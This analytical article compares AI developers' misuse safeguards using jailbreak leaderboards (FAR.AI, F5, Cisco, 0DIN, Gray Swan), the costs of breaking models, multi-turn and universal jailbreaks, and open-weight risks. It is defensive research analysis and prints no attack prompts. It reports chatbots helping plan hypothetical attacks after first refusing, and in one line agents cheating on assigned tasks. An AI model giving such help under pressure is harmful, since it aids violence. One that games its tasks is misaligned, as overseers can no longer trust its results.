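An attacker may also not need to switch to a less-protected model. In November, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that all four chatbots had supplied information for hypothetical attacks after first refusing. Getting some information is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and it may be enough for a simple attack.

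### What $500 buys

A small model shows when one company's safeguards protect everyone and when they don't. Suppose an attacker with budget B uses the most capable AI model whose safeguards cost no more than B to break. If AI model i has dangerous ability cᵢ and costs pᵢ to break, the attacker gets

A(B) = max { cᵢ : pᵢ ≤ B }

In July 2026, an attacker with $500 could afford to break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 ($58 by FAR.AI's average cost) or Gemini 3.1 Pro ($278), but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (more than $14,000). If SpaceXAI alone had strengthened its safeguards, the attacker could still have afforded to break Gemini's. If Google had done so too, the attacker would have had to use something outside the ranking.

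The next table adds invented scores for dangerous ability: 100 for Claude and GPT, 90 for Grok, 85 for Gemini, and 75 for the best open-weight model, which costs almost nothing to break.

| Safeguards strengthened | Attacker with $500 uses | Ability | Attacker with $100 uses | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grok | 90 | Grok | 90 |
| Gemini only | Grok | 90 | Grok | 90 |
| Grok only | Gemini | 85 | Open-weight model | 75 |
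| Both | Open-weight model | 75 | Open-weight model | 75 |

Strengthening Gemini alone achieves nothing against the $500 attacker, and strengthening Grok alone takes away 5 points, but strengthening both takes away 15. This is the best argument for a shared minimum standard, because much of the benefit appears only when the last weak company improves. If Gemini were the more capable of the two, strengthening it alone would help and strengthening Grok alone would achieve nothing.

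The $100 attacker, however, already couldn't afford to break Gemini, so strengthening Grok alone takes away all 15 points. Improving one weak model can therefore stop poorer attackers even if a richer one switches to another model.

The model also implies that risk depends on the most capable AI system an attacker can afford to break. That system need not be the one with the weakest safeguards, so FAR.AI's slogan is inaccurate.

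The results change with the risk domain. In biology, the safeguards of all four models held, so an attacker with $500 would have had to use a model outside the ranking. In cyber, breaking Gemini's safeguards costs $581 by FAR.AI's other cost measure, slightly more than that attacker could spend.

Attackers can also choose from many models outside the ranking. In October, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet.

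### When a weaker model is good enough

Whether one model can replace another depends on the task. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich said that militants use AI as an "operational assistant" for everyday problems. They got help with explosives, captured weapons and small-unit tactics from assistants far less capable than the four on the leaderboard. A newer model's extra ability hardly matters for these tasks, so an attacker can choose whichever model is easiest to break. Juelich, like FAR.AI, concluded that "we are only as strong as the weakest one."

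She didn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Safeguards also shouldn't be expected to stop some of the help. Fighters asked how to jump motorcycles over defensive trenches, a question Gleave doesn't think models should refuse. The advice had limited value. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

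For harder tasks, though, a model below a certain level of ability is useless. These tasks may include finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software or working out why a dangerous experiment failed. With the invented scores above, a task that requires 95 points of ability is possible only with Claude or GPT, so Grok's weak safeguards wouldn't matter. A task that requires 70 points is possible with the open-weight model, so strengthening Grok and Gemini wouldn't prevent it.

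Better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would make the most difference for tasks between 75 and 90 points, which these two weaker closed models can do but the best open-weight model can't. FAR.AI's data doesn't show how many dangerous tasks fall in that range. The range also changes when an open-weight developer releases a better model, because anyone can then do some tasks that only closed models could do before, however good the closed models' safeguards are.

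### The risks of shopping around

FAR.AI concedes that an attacker who is refused by one model may give up on the worst plans or get caught before finding a vulnerable one. This weakens the claim that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model, because each well-protected model the attacker tries first makes the attack more likely to fail.

Suppose an attacker tries the four models in random order. The attacker always breaks a weak model, and each of the two strong ones has a 20% chance of ending the search because the attacker gives up or is detected. The attacker then reaches a weak model 87% of the time. If one of the two weak models becomes strong, the chance falls to 74%, even though the other is as weak as before. If each strong model instead has a 50% chance of ending the search, the same change lowers the attacker's chance from 71% to 47%.

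The claim that frontier AI is only as safe as its least-protected model is most accurate for attackers who know which models are weak, because they don't have to search for one. FAR.AI's ranking gives that information to anyone. FAR.AI was probably right to name the models anyway, because customers and regulators need to know which companies to put pressure on.

Detection also works best within one company. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. But a person it bans can open an account with a competitor that doesn't know about the ban. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "no single company can counter these threats alone."

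Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a center where government officials with security clearances and representatives of AI companies would share information about threats. Gleave suggested that OpenRouter, a reseller, could attach a lasting pseudonym to each customer's requests, so that developers could recognize a suspicious customer without learning who it was. If companies shared such warnings, a refusal by one model could make the next one harder to misuse, and trying one model after another would become much riskier.

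None of this works against an attacker who downloads a model.

### How far behind are the downloadable models?

The ranking omits open-weight models, which are easy to jailbreak. Gleave expects that if every American company adopted the best existing safeguards, most of the remaining misuse would shift to open-weight models, which mostly come from China.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index on December 3, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Because the lag is only months, safeguards on closed models can delay an attacker's access to a given level of ability, but not for long. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, as the forum users found, but an attacker can rent it or use a company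 that hosts the model.

Moonshot tried to make its new model less dangerous before release by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points), and anyone who downloads the new model still gets a far better hacking tool than the old one.

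### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Gleave is more optimistic about filtering dangerous material out of the training data than about any other short-term defense for open-weight models. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker can still get at it. If the developer never trains the model on the material, there is much less to recover. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in this way.

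An attacker could put the knowledge back with further training, but Gleave guesses this would probably take hundreds of billions of tokens of text. Removing refusals takes far less. Even so, FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks to get a new open-weight model working with its retraining tools, which suggests that the difficulty of changing a model's weights already deters some attackers.

The method works better for biological weapons than for hacking. Few users need a model that knows how to produce anthrax, so a developer can drop the relevant papers without making the model much less useful. Hacking, however, has a lot in common with ordinary programming. The podcast's notes give the example of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer and is not very different from normal operating-system software. A model that learns to program well will pick up much of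 what an attacker needs, and Kimi's high score after the removal fits this explanation.

For knowledge that some professionals do need, Gleave mentioned gradient routing, a training technique that confines dangerous abilities to one part of a model. The developer could then publish the rest and give the dangerous part only to vetted users.

Filtering has not become common. Gleave's charitable explanation is that the first and largest stage of training costs far more than any other, so developers don't want to change a recipe that works. Companies with closed models can also rely on their other safeguards. He expects open-weight developers to adopt filtering first because they have fewer alternatives.

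FAR.AI plans to test it on close copies of two models from the chipmaker Nvidia, at about $100,000 per run for the smaller and $2 million for the larger. It intends to publish the filters and data it considers safe to release and share the rest privately with developers. FAR.AI has expertise in this research but also a stake in it, since it is starting a $2 million grant program for open-weight safety.

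Filtering would also make the safeguards on closed models more valuable. In the worked example, strengthening both Grok and Gemini lowers the ability available to an attacker with $500 by only 15 points, because the attacker can still use an open-weight model that scores 75. If filtering had lowered that model's score to 50, the same improvements would lower it by 40 points.

### Where would a serious incident come from?

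When the leaderboard came out, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, said that AI researchers broadly expect grim incidents of biological, cyber or chemical misuse within months rather than years. If a major one happens in the near or medium term, he thinks it will almost certainly come "from a system that was not deployed with state-of-the-art safeguards".

His forecast is easier to defend than FAR.AI's slogan because it could be right even if attackers never switch models. Suppose 80% of serious attempts involve well-protected models and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 20% involve poorly protected models and succeed half the time. Poorly protected models would then account for about 93% of the successes (0.10 out of 0.108).

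"Almost certainly" depends, though, on how well the best safeguards resist a determined attacker. If attempts on well-protected models succeeded 10% of the time, poorly protected models would account for only 56% of the successes. Because FAR.AI used static attacks, its results can't rule out a 10% success rate, and someone planning a major attack would have good reason to keep adapting their approach.

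## Do other tests find the same gap, and how do newer models do?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also rank ahead of Google's and SpaceXAI's on most other tests, though the size of the gap varies. FAR.AI doesn't appear to have added a model to the leaderboard since July, so the evidence on newer models comes from other groups. Grok 4.7 has nearly caught up with the Claude models on one index. Another test found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon is still easier to break than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

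### Other rankings from 2026

The security company F5 publishes a monthly Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), which scores models out of 100 on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections (hostile instructions inserted into the text a model reads). The index covers harmful and policy-violating output in general, a much broader scope than FAR.AI's five risk domains.

F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in August, 98.01, and Grok 4.5 the lowest, 45.20. The models F5 added that month included GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored 90.56, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, the model FAR.AI tested. Grok 4.5 scored far below Grok 4.3's 70.28, which supports FAR.AI's finding that SpaceXAI's newer model was no safer than the old one outside biology.

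No Google model made the top ten on this index in any of the eleven monthly tables, from October 2025 to August 2026, in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.44 in March, when the tenth-place model scored about 86.

F5 also scores how well models resist attacks while working as agents, which FAR.AI did not test. No model from Google or SpaceXAI appears in the top ten of any of those eleven tables. This suggests that the two companies' problems extend beyond chat, but the evidence is weak because F5 may not have tested every model.

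F5 sells a product that filters what goes into and comes out of AI models, and another that attacks models to find their weaknesses. Low scores help it sell both, which is a reason to be careful with its more alarming comments. But this incentive doesn't explain why Claude would score higher than Grok, since F5 can sell filters to users of either.

Cisco, which also sells security products, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with attacks spread over several turns. According to Cisco's *Proprietary problems*, the success rate was higher with the multi-turn attacks, rising from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points against both Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. These models are all older than the ones FAR.AI ranked, but the order of the companies is the same. Cisco recommends a manual review of any model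 whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which would include GPT-5.4 but not Claude Opus 4.5.

One ranking, from Mozilla's AI bug-bounty program 0DIN, gives a different result. 0DIN tests models with attacks that researchers have submitted and its staff have confirmed. In its *LLM rankings*, GPT-5.4 is the riskiest model listed, with 36% of attacks succeeding, followed by Grok 4.20 at 34%, Gemini 3.5 Flash at 18% and Claude 4.5 Haiku at 14%. The attacks partly reflect which models researchers chose to target. If many of them targeted OpenAI's models, their attacks would work best on those models. Still, F5 gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95 in May, so a buyer could reach opposite conclusions about it from two reputable lists.

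The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, ran the covert tests in which four popular chatbots helped plan hypothetical attacks. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that the office randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bomb or an attack on the power grid, and labeled the results only Platform A to D. The results therefore can't be used to rank the developers. Each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. The investigators ran the tests in the spring of 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

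### Why the gaps differ in size

Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are expressed. Claude Fable 5's CASI score is about twice Grok 4.5's (98.01 against 45.20), but Grok falls about 28 times as far short of 100 (54.80 points against 1.99). A scale that stops at 100 makes strong models look alike, while a count of failures or the price of breaking a model's safeguards shows larger differences between them.

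The strength of the attacks matters just as much. Suppose attack strength follows a bell curve, and a model breaks whenever an attack is stronger than its safeguards. Model B's safeguards are one standard deviation stronger than model A's. The table shows how often each model breaks under three sets of attacks, each set two standard deviations stronger than the one before.

| Attacks used | Model A breaks | Model B breaks | Ratio |
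|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |
| Medium | 50% | 16% | 3 |
| Strong | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |

Every row compares the same models, and model B always does better, but its lead shrinks from seventeenfold to almost nothing. A test shows a much larger gap between models when it uses attacks that the best ones nearly always resist. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always resisted FAR.AI's static attacks.

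F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) tested one newly published attack on 26 models from nine developers and found that it worked 71.3% of the time on average. The attack succeeded 35% of the time against the most resistant model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 94% of the time against the least resistant, Qwen3 Max. Anthropic's models were still the hardest to break as a group, with an average of 47.5%, but the averages for the worst groups were only about twice as high.

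Tests can also rank models differently, as 0DIN's does, because safeguards differ in which attacks they stop. A model with an excellent filter for coded text and a poor one for long conversations will score well or badly depending on which of these an evaluator tries more often. F5, Cisco and FAR.AI used different attacks and counted different kinds of harm, but Google and SpaceXAI looked weak in all three tests, so one odd choice of attacks is unlikely to explain the result.

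Test results also depend on what attackers are allowed to do. Gleave says open-weight models always break within hours, but in August F5 gave NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra a CASI score of 94.65, higher than GPT-5.6 Terra's. F5 attacks models without changing their weights, so a high CASI score is little evidence that an open-weight model would withstand someone who can change them.

### Hours of expert work

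The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is almost certainly the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described, since seven hours is 42 times ten minutes.

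AISI, which has tested more than 30 frontier systems, also found that safeguards vary between models. But AISI deliberately doesn't compare named developers in its report, so the report can't confirm that Google and SpaceXAI are behind. It shows that a gap of this size can open up within half a year. A gap of 40 times or more between companies in July 2026 is therefore quite believable, particularly if some had worked on the problem for a year longer than others.

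At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the expert time needed to break the safeguards would cost $17 for the easier model and $700 for the harder one. If the weeks of expert work needed for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came to two 40-hour weeks, that work would cost $8,000. FAR.AI's higher estimate of more than $14,000 covers API use but not labor.

### Was the leaderboard the first of its kind?

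In 2025, the French company PRISM Eval published a ranking that estimated how many attempts it took to get harmful behavior from each model, and the estimates varied 300-fold. The Cognitive Revolution's claim that FAR.AI's leaderboard was the first systematic comparison of safeguards is therefore wrong if taken literally.

PRISM Eval's measure is also close to FAR.AI's in principle, since anyone could have converted its attempt counts into dollars using the developers' price lists. The main difference is that PRISM Eval counted attempts to obtain a harmful behavior, while FAR.AI's attacker has to find a universal jailbreak.

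Other groups had already compared developers on dangerous requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of national-security risks, with a public leaderboard at the data company Scale AI. Experts wrote the adversarial prompts, and a panel of AI judges scored the answers against criteria specific to each prompt, much as FAR.AI's judges did a year later. The test also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one to identify models that refuse too much.

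*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested ten commercial models with 200 new prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 180 prompts from FORTRESS. The attack success rate was lowest on Claude Opus 4, at 2%, and highest on Mistral Small, at 96%. The prompts covered most of the same weapons as FAR.AI's tests.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes a narrower, more defensible claim, that the Minimal Standard is "the first shared bar that every frontier model can be measured against". The earlier rankings show which model is ahead, but a model can come first in a weak field, and none of the rankings appears to set a level that every developer should reach. FAR.AI combined such a level with a price for reusable attacks. Comparing developers, combining known attacks and measuring the attacker's effort were not new individually.

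### What has FAR.AI tested since July?

All four developers on the leaderboard have released newer models since July, but FAR.AI has apparently announced no new entries. The attacks it has published since then were on other targets. In September it used an adaptive attack on Qoder, a coding agent, and got past the agent's safeguards on 27 of 30 malicious cyber requests.

In November FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model from which Moonshot had tried to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. The model almost always refused direct harmful requests, but with one short, reusable jailbreak it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The jailbreak worked in every area FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI has not yet published its promised ranking of open-weight models, but this result is a good indication of what the ranking would show.

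### Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public jailbreaking contests, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1. The tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Gray Swan tests 54 models with attacks from its contests, and some of these attacks run over several turns. The table shows the results for three models released in November. The last column is the average number of attempts needed to break a model's chemical safeguards, which is 1 divided by the chance per attempt if attempts are independent.

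| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts per chemical break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 71 |

Google is behind OpenAI again, but by a factor of two to four instead of fifty. After ten independent attempts, an attacker would have a 44% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards at least once, compared with 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. After 50, the chances would be 95% and 51%.

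These percentages aren't directly comparable with FAR.AI's, because Gray Swan counts single breaks and its attacks come from people who compete for prizes by adapting to their targets. A model could have a 5.7% break rate because one attack in 18 works every time, or because every attack works 5.7% of the time. It would have universal jailbreaks only in the first case. So the 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't mean that OpenAI's safeguards have weakened since FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol.

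Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted FAR.AI's attacks best in biology, but Gemini 4 Neon broke slightly more often in biology than in chemistry. Google may have improved its chemical safeguards, or its biology safeguards may be better at stopping fixed attacks than the kind Gray Swan collects. Neon is only one of three Gemini 4 models that Gray Swan lists, so the others might do better or worse.

Gray Swan's latest contest, held from November 16 to 27, shows how rare successful attacks have become. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly three quarters of the participants never broke a model. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). The NVIDIA model that did so well on F5's index is a different but related model, which is another reason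 not to rely on one kind of test.

Press coverage of the launch focused on a different gap, in how often models cheat on their assigned tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the seven models least likely to cheat all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This isn't evidence about jailbreaks, because a model can be honest in its own work and still help a user who tricks it.

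### Did Grok really go from 16 to 93?

F5 gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, and by late November SpaceXAI's newer Grok 4.7 was third on F5's list with 93.31. Much of the difference probably comes from a change in F5's test rather than from better safeguards.

Between July and August, Grok 4.3's score rose from 16.25 to 70.28, Claude Sonnet 5's from 93.08 to 97.62, and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 76.08 to 91.68. Each increase closed about 65% of the gap between the model's July score and 100. The five other models with published scores for both months closed between 53% and 67% of theirs. Six developers are unlikely to have improved existing models by such similar proportions in one month. More likely, F5 made the test easier or changed how it calculates the score.

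Scores on F5's index have moved like this before. CalypsoAI, which developed the index before F5 took it over, once replaced its 10,000 attack prompts with a new set written by AI agents, and average scores fell 12.5%.

The scale seems to have been steadier since August. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* listed Claude Sonnet 5 at 98.00 in late November, up from 97.62, and Claude Opus 5 at 93.05, down from 94.68. Grok 4.5's 45.20 in August is therefore a much better baseline for measuring SpaceXAI's progress than Grok 4.3's 16.25 in July. The improvement from that baseline is still large, with the shortfall from 100 dropping from 54.80 to 6.69. F5 labels the new entry "Grok 4.7 High", which probably refers to the reasoning level. If F5 ran Grok 4.5 at a lower level, some of the gain could come from that difference.

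The improvement may not last, because Grok's scores have risen and fallen sharply before.

| F5's list | Grok model | Score | Highest score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Grok 4 | 76.06 | 94.19 |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 89.61 | 98.30 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 93.08 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 70.28 | 98.01 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 45.20 | 98.01 |
| Late November 2026 | Grok 4.7 High | 93.31 | 98.00 |

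When Grok 4.20 did well in April, F5 wondered whether SpaceXAI had permanently changed the model's behavior or only rewritten its system prompt, a change it could easily reverse. The next two versions did much worse. Outsiders can't tell from an overall score which kind of change SpaceXAI made for Grok 4.7, or whether it covers the chemical, nuclear and explosives requests on which FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards.

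Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.30 on the November list, about six points below Claude Fable 5's score in August. Anthropic had loosened some of its filters in between, which could explain part of the drop, but F5 ran the newer model at maximum effort and may have changed its attacks. The top ten doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Google model.

### Counting harmless answers

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also appeared on December 1. It combines five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and a new test of common jailbreak techniques. It covers CBRNE and cyber, along with self-harm and child safety, but leaves out subjects such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

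A model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with refusals counting more. If refusals counted for two thirds of the score, a model that refused everything would get 67, while one that made the right choice 90% of the time on both kinds of request would get 90. Broad filters, such as those Anthropic had around Claude Fable 5 in July, can therefore lower a developer's score more on this index than on FAR.AI's.

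Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with the filters in place. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without added filters, because a motivated attacker would use them that way. This avoids the problem with F5's high score for Nemotron. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and Gray Swan and Cisco are among its supporters. None of the four developers that FAR.AI ranked is on the published partner list.

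### Did the leaderboard change anything?

No developer appears to have credited FAR.AI's findings for a change in its safeguards. SpaceXAI is the most plausible candidate for having made changes because of them, since it had FAR.AI's unredacted report and released a Grok model that scored much better within four months of the leaderboard's launch. But Grok 4.20 had also done well on F5's index in April, before the leaderboard existed, so SpaceXAI didn't need the report to reach a high score. Rerunning the July attacks on Grok 4.7 would show whether SpaceXAI has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.
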